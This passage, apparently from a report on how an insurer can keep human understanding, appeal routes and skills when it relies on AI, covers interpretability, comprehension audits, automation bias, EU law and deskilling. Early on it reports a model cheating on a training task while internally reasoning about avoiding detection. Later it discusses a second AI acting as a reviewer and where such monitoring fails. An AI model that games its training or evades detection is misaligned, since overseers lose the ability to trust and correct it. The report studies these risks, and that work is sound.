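Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model directly. One method, Anthropic's Circuit Tracer, builds a simpler stand-in for the model and draws a graph of the steps that led to one output on one prompt, as *WASD* (2026) explains. Such a graph can suggest which words mattered and what the model did with them, but it describes an approximation of the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses a different method to produce similar graphs, acknowledges that its explanations are incomplete. Such a graph doesn't contain enough information to calculate the model's answer.

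Another method translates a model's internal states into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes two cases where this helped. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations suggested that it was internally working out how to avoid detection. They also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

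Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two others on a harder task. They gave an AI agent a model's response and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. None of the three methods made the agent's predictions more accurate. Their output often included both the relevant fact and the behaviour but seldom connected them. When a change did alter the behaviour, the sentence translations stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

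The researchers let the tools read internal states but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Similar tools had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Investigators can therefore use interpretability to decide where to look, but they can't yet use it to prove why a model refused a claim. Customers of a closed model usually can't use these tools, because the tools require access to the model's internals. An insurer that runs an open-weight model could use them, but it would still need to confirm any finding by changing the claim and running the model again.

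### Predicting new cases

To test whether staff understand the system's general behaviour, the insurer can give them claims that neither they nor the model has processed and ask them to write down what the model will decide. Raw accuracy can overstate their understanding, because if the model approves 85 per cent of claims, someone who always predicts approval will be right 85 per cent of the time. Staff who reach 94 per cent have gained 9 of the 15 points available above that baseline, or 60 per cent on the formula that Mayne and colleagues use. As in the switching test, the insurer should deliberately include rare kinds of claim and score them separately.

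*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes predicting a model's output from predicting how that output will change when the input changes. The insurer should ask for both. A reader may know from experience that the model usually refers claims for burst pipes in new flats, but not know whether the age of the flat or the age of the policy matters. She would then struggle to write the rule for another model.

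Staff need to repeat the test whenever the system's version changes. If their accuracy falls from 94 to 88 per cent, the written specification no longer describes the system accurately. Their wrong predictions show which kinds of claim the new version handles differently, and experienced readers can then decide whether the change is an improvement.

### Rebuilding without the AI

Suppose provider A's coding model wrote the program that checks whether a policy covers a loss. On a test copy, a colleague makes the program ignore the excess on older policies. A team then has two days to find and repair the fault without provider A's model. The team should do the exercise once with the second provider's model, which it would still have after a withdrawal, and once with no AI, in case both providers fail together. The hours this takes are part of the insurer's exit time, and every question the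 team can't answer from the specification shows a gap in it.

A cheaper alternative is to ask the people responsible to explain their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI laboratories, where models now write most of the code. Auditors would choose a piece of work and question the researchers responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one of them would have to be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process, though nobody would have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. If the researchers failed the audit, the laboratory would pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it.

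If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 25 per cent, 17 audits find a failure 99 per cent of the time. With *f* at 5 per cent, they find one only 58 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent takes 90 audits. A small number of audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but may miss a few badly understood programs, so the insurer should always audit the programs that can refuse or pay claims. Bodkin and colleagues haven't tried their proposal in practice. Being able to explain a program also doesn't prove that someone can repair it under pressure, which is a reason to do the repair exercise for the most important components.

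### When AI writes faster than people can read

Software is the hardest current case because AI can produce more of it than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) completed per engineer.

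When the company reached its goal after ten months, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

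Of every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review and 39 had written comments. It now handles about 310 for every 100 it handled before, and roughly 99 of those have no human review and 65 have written comments. People comment on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many go through without human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say this measure would miss many defects and any decline in maintainability. It also can't show whether anyone still understands the code, because a program can run for years without needing a repair.

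Counting reviews can miss a decline in how closely people review. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes with signs of AI use. Fewer comments might mean cleaner code, but reviewers who are short of time would also comment less.

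Reviewers also use AI to understand the code they review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the same provider supplies the model that writes the code and the model that explains it, developers lose both when that provider withdraws its service.

### A million lines in eleven days

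Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. In May 2026, its creator used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5 to translate them into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, at a cost of about $165,000, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success.

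The translation added about a million lines. Reading them carefully at 500 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, or a full working year. Instead, Sumner had two other copies of Claude review every change. He showed them the change without the author's reasoning and told them to assume the change was wrong. He checked whether they were catching real discrepancies, and read many files himself with the old and new code side by side. He also ran Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks, and confirmed that the system hadn't skipped any.

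This kind of review can show that the checking process works on the samples a person has examined, but not that a person has understood every line, which Sumner doesn't claim. He argues that the team can maintain the new Rust code because it closely follows the old Zig code, so anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. This is plausible, but it depends on understanding that people gained when they wrote the original. A company that asks AI for an entirely new program has no original to compare it with.

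The tests caught many faults but missed at least 19, which the team has since fixed. One came from a check that looked almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust removes that kind of check from the released version. That code also updated a list of files, so the update worked for developers but stopped working for users. Another fault cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

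Tests can replace understanding when the aim is to reproduce existing behaviour, as it was for Bun. They help less when someone has to change that behaviour, because a test records that a claim should go to an investigator but not why. They also cover only cases like those in the test set. If the insurer's new program handles 3,000 randomly chosen old claims without an error, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on similar claims is below about 0.1 per cent. That could still mean up to about 500 errors a year among its 500,000 claims, and the result gives no assurance about a type of policy introduced next month.

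Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began using the Rust version on 17 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable to customers. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of the program. Finished code runs without the model that wrote it, so losing a coding model stops repairs and improvements but leaves the program running. This gives the insurer some time, provided its team can fix the next serious fault. Bun's team hasn't reported trying to fix a serious fault without Claude. Claude still writes fixes for faults that automated testing finds, and people review them.

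An insurer can't afford to have people study every line of code, and it doesn't need to. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of which parts people no longer read. The insurer could let AI alone review the layout of a monthly report but require two employees to be able to explain and repair the program that calculates payments.

### Borrowed understanding

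People take medicines and board aircraft without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone discovered why they helped. An insurer could reasonably ask why it should hold a well-performing model to a higher standard.

The objection is right about the model's inner workings, and none of the three tests requires anyone to know them. But patients and passengers can rely on drugs and aircraft they don't understand because other people do understand them. Clinical trials establish how a drug affects people in general, and regulators examine the results before the company can sell the drug. After a plane crash, investigators use the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened. Licensed mechanics know how to repair the aircraft, and pilots have to pass exams before they fly it.

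For AI, such institutions are few and weak. Bodkin and colleagues note that US bank regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from their revised 2026 guidance on managing models because they were "novel and rapidly evolving". Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers a company's management processes, not whether its staff understand its systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, but it doesn't specify how well overseers must understand this.

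There are only a few independent evaluators, and they mostly depend on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give some of them access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could explain some of what people don't understand about the models, but they won't know the insurer's water-damage rule or the program that applies it.

Drugs also change less often than AI models. A manufacturer generally needs a regulator's approval before it alters a medicine's formula, so the trial results still apply to the pills on sale. An AI provider can update a model within weeks of a customer testing it.

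The insurer is also more like an airline than a passenger, because other people depend on its service. An airline doesn't need to design engines, but it does need mechanics who can repair its aircraft and pilots who can fly them when the autopilot disconnects.

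## Keeping the power to challenge and overturn AI outputs

Staff who can explain why a model made a wrong decision may still leave that decision in place. Somebody has to dispute it, and somebody else needs the time, the evidence and the authority to reverse it. Suppose a plumber charges one of the insurer's customers £1,840 to repair a burst pipe, the model reads the total as £184, and the insurer pays her £184. Six things have to happen before the error is fully put right:

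1. The customer learns that a model read her invoice. If nobody tells her, she may assume that a person thought the repair too expensive, and argue about plumbers' rates instead.
2. She gets reasons she can use. "We read the invoice total as £184" shows her the mistake, but "we assessed your evidence carefully" gives her nothing to dispute.
3. Her complaint reaches someone who can change the payment. This fails if the call centre can only send the claim back to the same model.
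4. The reviewer looks at evidence that hasn't passed through the model. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary will see £184 and conclude that the payment was right.
5. The insurer pays the difference and corrects its records. Otherwise, the fraud software may treat her as someone who claimed ten times her bill.
6. The insurer looks for other customers with the same problem. If the model misreads that plumber's invoices, all his customers are affected, but complaints staff may close her case without telling the people who run the model.

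If each of the six steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 26 per cent of errors are corrected (0.8⁶). Making one step perfect raises this to 33 per cent, so a company that writes excellent explanations but neglects the other steps will still leave most errors uncorrected.

### What European law provides

European law is strongest on the first three steps. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

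The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA argued it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It was also concerned about a gap in protection, since a bank may not know how the agency calculated the score and so can't explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

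Our insurer's staff approve every proposal the model makes, so the insurer might argue that no machine decides alone. That argument is weak if they approve almost everything without looking at it. SCHUFA concerned two separate companies and didn't settle this question, but European data protection authorities have long advised that Article 22 still applies when human involvement is only token.

A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned what explanation a person can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough.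 It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An insurer, for example, could learn this by rerunning altered versions of a claim. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them.

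| Provision | What it offers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and usually a human review | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation from the deployer | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee and override | From 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

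The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, set the dates for Article 14. It postponed most rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also exempts systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

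Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. A deployer could also read the exemption for older systems as covering Article 86, because the exemption refers to the whole Act. Courts may reject both arguments, but a person who asks for an explanation today can't be sure they will.

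Article 22 could also change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that this change appeared to be missing from an early draft by the member states. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would let companies treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show that it was made with abusive intent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. The present Article 22 applies until then.

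These rights have large gaps. Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, so the customer with the burst pipe couldn't use Article 86 even if they lived in Germany. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule, although people can still ask for human intervention. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation but not to a different decision. Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 requires a company to look for other people who suffered the same error.

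### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Netherlands had courts, an ombudsman and a formal right to object when its tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits. The authority paid them in advance and later recovered the money from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013, it scored applications by their risk of being wrong, using a model trained on past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect.

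*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the applications with the highest scores went to an official who wasn't told why the model had selected them. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model selected people for investigation, but officials' decisions and the law caused much of the harm. Under the authority's interpretation of the law, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and fell €200 short could therefore have to repay the full amount. A separate team of investigators also stopped payments to all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, so some families lost their benefit without the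 model's involvement.

Parents did object, but the process for challenging decisions failed at nearly every step. They didn't know that a model had scored them. Officials asked for more documents without saying what was missing, and some parents who requested their files received mostly blacked-out pages. Objections dragged on while families went without the money. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a parent who had made an honest mistake and had good evidence could still lose in court.

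The scandal came to light when people outside the authority compared cases. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran one of the affected agencies, saw that its customers all had the same problem. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families, whose payments had stopped in 2014, and recommended compensation. An adviser inside the authority also concluded that year that it had acted wrongly, but her memo didn't become public until 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. In December 2020 the report of a parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned a month later.

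For those 232 families, more than six years passed between the first stopped payments and the inquiry's report. Each objection looked like one family's dispute over paperwork, and the officials handling it had no reason to ask how many others were like it. The case is weaker evidence about AI, since a harsh rule applied by hand would also have ruined many families, but the model let the authority find more people to apply the rule to.

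### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

A Dutch official who received a high score without reasons had little basis to disagree with it. Better-informed people also accept wrong outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, and Article 14 of the AI Act lists it as a risk that overseers must be aware of.

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included judging AI output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Both groups could ignore the advice and use their normal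 reference sources.

Doctors given correct AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't know from it whether the doctors would have done better alone. They had taken a course on AI, but bad advice still lowered their scores.

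Experience seems to offer partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the system was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All the radiologists could see the scans themselves, so access to independent evidence helps only if reviewers trust their own reading of it.

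Explanations can make people rely more on wrong AI answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when they came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For the insurer, this suggests showing the invoice next to the proposed payment instead of a fluent paragraph justifying the payment.

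The effort of disagreeing also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. If the insurer's staff can approve a payment with one click but have to fill in a form to change it, they will probably miss more errors. The insurer could instead let them flag a doubtful claim with one click and leave the correction to a colleague.

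Reviewers can also reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an insurer that chooses its review software by asking staff what they like may choose less effective software.

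Deciding first takes longer because the reviewer has to read the whole claim. The insurer could require it for refusals and large payments, and for a random sample of everything else.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an authority makes 10,000 decisions a day and 4 per cent are wrong. If 5 per cent of the 400 people wronged appeal and all succeed, their appeals reveal 20 errors and leave 380 undetected. Having staff review every decision for ten minutes would take about 1,667 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

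A random audit takes much less staff time. If staff check 200 of the 10,000 decisions, they will find about 8 errors in 33 hours, or roughly one every four hours. Appeals find errors faster because people often know when a decision about them is wrong. Even if 1 per cent of the 9,600 people with correct decisions also appeal, the authority handles 116 appeals in about 19 hours and finds 20 errors, roughly one an hour.

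But the authority can't tell from appeals how many errors it makes. If its error rate doubles to 8 per cent while the share of wronged people who appeal halves to 2.5 per cent, it still sees 20 justified appeals a day. That share could easily halve if the authority shortened its letters or made its appeal form harder to find. People who were overpaid rarely appeal. People who appeal also tend to have more time, confidence and command of the language than those who don't, so the errors found through appeals may not be typical.

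The audit doesn't depend on complaints. Eight errors in 200 decisions suggest an error rate of about 2 to 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After five days, 40 errors in 1,000 decisions would narrow the range to 3–5.4 per cent.

The auditors have to decide each case before they see the AI's answer. If they see it first and accept half of its errors, they will find 4 errors instead of 8 and report an error rate of 2 per cent.

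A random sample can also miss a badly treated minority. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily decisions concern foster parents and 40 of those are wrong. A sample of 200 will include about two of the foster parents' cases, too few to reveal the problem. If the auditors pick another 50 cases from this group, they will find about 20 errors. They should use appeals to help decide which groups to sample, because three similar complaints from foster parents are a good reason to check other foster parents' cases.

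The insurer can use the same method to catch the faulty update that raises its model's misreadings from 1 to 4 per cent, which it has ten working days to notice. Suppose it audits 50 claims a day, which takes about one full-time reader, and investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors in a week. This rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2 weeks out of 100 at the old error rate, and would detect the new rate in the first week nearly nine times in ten, by which time the update would have caused about 300 additional errors. If only 5 per cent of affected customers appealed, justified appeals would rise from one a day to four, and the insurer might attribute the increase to chance for several days.

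Once the insurer finds the cause, it should rerun every claim the faulty version handled, check any changed results against the original invoices, and repay customers without waiting for them to complain.

### A second AI as reviewer

Another model could check all 10,000 decisions. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the correct ones, which gives 280 real errors and 480 false alarms. Staff can review these 760 cases in about 127 hours, less than a tenth of the time a full review would take. They could correct up to 70 per cent of the errors this way, far more than through appeals or a small audit.

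The models agree on the other 120 errors, and different models often make the same mistakes. Agreement may also make staff more confident in a wrong answer than they were with one model. The reviewing model should work from the original documents without seeing the first model's answer or reasoning, since it might otherwise repeat the mistake. Even then, both models will get the answer wrong if the scanner cuts the last digit off an invoice.

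People therefore still need to audit cases the second model hasn't flagged. In this example, 120 of the 9,240 unflagged decisions are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain between two and three errors on average. If the auditors regularly find many more, the second model is catching fewer errors than its operators think. A second AI also can't replace the human intervention that Article 22 requires.

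Checking decisions with more models doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong. If the Dutch authority had asked a second AI or an auditor to check its benefit recoveries against the all-or-nothing rule, either would have confirmed most of them. Reviewers need a way to report decisions that follow the rule but are unjust, and those reports have to go to someone who can change the rule.

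## Preserving the human skills a fallback needs

In its plans, the insurer assumes that each of its 40 readers can handle 20 claims a day without the model. They could when the insurer bought the model, but they have since spent two years approving its proposals. If they can no longer do the work, the queue will reach its limit of 10,000 claims after five days instead of eight.

AI can affect skill in three ways that people often confuse. Experienced workers may lose a skill, while newcomers may never acquire it because the model has done the work since their first day. Others may keep the skill but become slower or less sure of themselves. Regular practice can prevent the loss, but newcomers need training, and those who have only become slower or less confident may need just a few days to recover.

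The insurer has to measure both speed and accuracy to tell these effects apart. A reader who used to process 20 claims a day with one mistake has lost speed if she now processes 14 just as accurately, and skill if she still processes 20 but makes four mistakes. A newcomer has no earlier score, so the insurer has to compare him with someone who trained without AI.

There is little evidence on speed and confidence. One junior programmer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said it sometimes felt as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well", which could be self-doubt or an accurate judgement. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

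### Experienced people who stop practising

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

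*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95 per cent range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this fall. It also notes that the study wasn't randomised, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

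| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and those three found the fewest polyps.

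The trial doesn't rule out a loss among the experienced doctors either. Its range of plausible results includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for the insurer, because its first days without the model would resemble the Polish study and its growing queue would leave the readers little time to readjust. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held up for three years after doctors began using it, though they may have improved with experience over that time.

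### People who learn with AI

Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 with high-school mathematics students. According to Yao, students with an ordinary chat interface got 48 per cent better grades in practice but 17 per cent worse grades in an exam without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints also improved practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

The researchers compared the students with others who had no AI, rather than with their own earlier scores, so the result is evidence about learning, not forgetting. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) confuses the two by using the study's 17 per cent figure to estimate how fast people forget. AI can also improve learning when the alternative is no help at all. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got hints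 written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who got none.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a later quiz taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to a summary by Anthropic. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

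Seven programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent in the quiz, while four who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent. The programmers chose their own approach, so the seven may have scored higher because they were more capable or more interested. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and none of the participants needed the library for their job.

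Other experiments found benefits that lasted after people stopped using AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. Students who used AI to write a memo on the relevant law did better than the control group when they later applied that law without AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite, according to an abstract reposted by the blog Centennial Man (2026). Midwest Frontier AI objects that the control group also used AI, as a final editor, but those students used it only to revise work they had already done unaided.

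The newsletter The Signal reports on a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. Those who had used AI did 0.32 standard deviations better on a later task without it, which puts their average ahead of about 63 per cent of those who had not used it. Senior lawyers improved, but juniors did no better on average, and Yao notes that more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some juniors to learn and allowed others to avoid learning.

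*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. With only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference. Still, the software only marked suspicious spots, so the trainees had to handle the camera and examine each spot themselves.

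Most of these results fit the simple explanation that people learn with AI if they still have to think. Employers can't easily tell from finished work whether people are still thinking. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI use had skill ratings that rose about 6 per cent less. Among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI, there was no significant difference. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, but concludes that tests without AI can show who learns from it and who lets it replace their practice.

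*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that this evidence does not prove AI is eroding skills across the economy. The controlled studies are small, and the data companies collect on AI use record what people produce with it, not what they learn.

### Judgement may fade before routine

People get no practice at the parts of a job that AI takes over completely, but they keep practising the parts they still do by hand. Casner and colleagues found this pattern among airline pilots. Park and colleagues report that the pilots had kept their manual flying skills well, but that 38 per cent failed basic tests of situation awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what is happening to it). Airline pilots typically still fly by hand for 5 to 15 minutes per flight, while the automation tracks the aircraft's position throughout.

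Park and colleagues treat the 38 per cent as a 38 per cent loss of skill, which doesn't follow, because a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little. The contrast between manual and mental skills is more informative than the size of the loss. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also fell furthest behind in finding errors, although they were learning a skill rather than losing one. Two professions are too few to establish a general rule.

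The order matters because somebody has to notice that a model is faulty before the insurer's readers can take over. An overall test score can hide a loss of judgement in people, just as it can hide a new model's weakness on rare claims. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 claims need an investigator. If the readers used to spot 14 of them and now spot 9, their overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

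### Setting up a skills reserve

A skills reserve is a group of people who can do an organisation's important work without AI, and whose skills the organisation maintains. The insurer can set one up in five steps.

1. Name the tasks the fallback needs. "Claims handling" is too vague, because it hides the difference between copying a sum from an invoice and noticing that the invoice looks wrong. The insurer should list each task and write down what counts as doing it correctly.
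2. Decide how many people must be able to do them. Suppose the prepared switch to a second provider overruns to seven working days. To keep the queue below 10,000, the readers must handle about 571 claims a day, which takes 29 people. Another 15 have to check payments while the fraud score is unavailable. If one person in ten is away, the insurer needs 49 people, nine more than it has. If lack of practice slowed the readers to 15 claims a day, it would need 60.
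3. Set regular practice without AI. The insurer already audits 50 claims a day, and its auditors decide each one before they see the model's answer, so the audits can double as practice. Shared among 49 people, they give each person about five claims a week.
4. Test everyone without AI every three months, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell within about that time. Each person gets a day's work of 20 claims, of which ten need an investigator.
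5. Train newcomers to do the work themselves, including those who have never done it without AI.

Someone has to supervise the tests. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers fixed the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. The insurer could use computers that have no access to AI.

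If the pass mark is spotting eight of the ten claims that need an investigator, a reader who normally spots 60 per cent of such claims will fail 83 per cent of the time. A good reader, who spots 90 per cent, will still fail 7 per cent of the time. Three or four of 49 good readers would therefore fail through bad luck, so the insurer should retest anyone who fails before retraining them. It also needs to count unnecessary referrals, because a reader could otherwise pass by sending every claim to an investigator.

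The insurer may be tempted to neglect the newcomers because the effect will take some years to appear. If 15 per cent of the 49 leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 22 will still have the skills after five years, even if none of them forgets anything.

AI can also take over the work that newcomers used to learn from. Yao describes research which found that when hospitals introduced surgical robots, the expert at the console needed less help from trainees, so the trainees got less practice. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior programmers no longer needed to ask how to write something, because they got the answer from AI. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) fears that young lawyers will miss the drafting and research that teach them to judge uncertain questions.

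If Orzeszko and colleagues' result holds more widely, the insurer doesn't have to keep AI away from its trainees. For the first 500 claims, a trainee could decide each one alone, then see the model's answer and discuss any difference with an experienced reader. Trainees who passed the test could then start work with the model's proposals in front of them.

### Four ways to organise the practice

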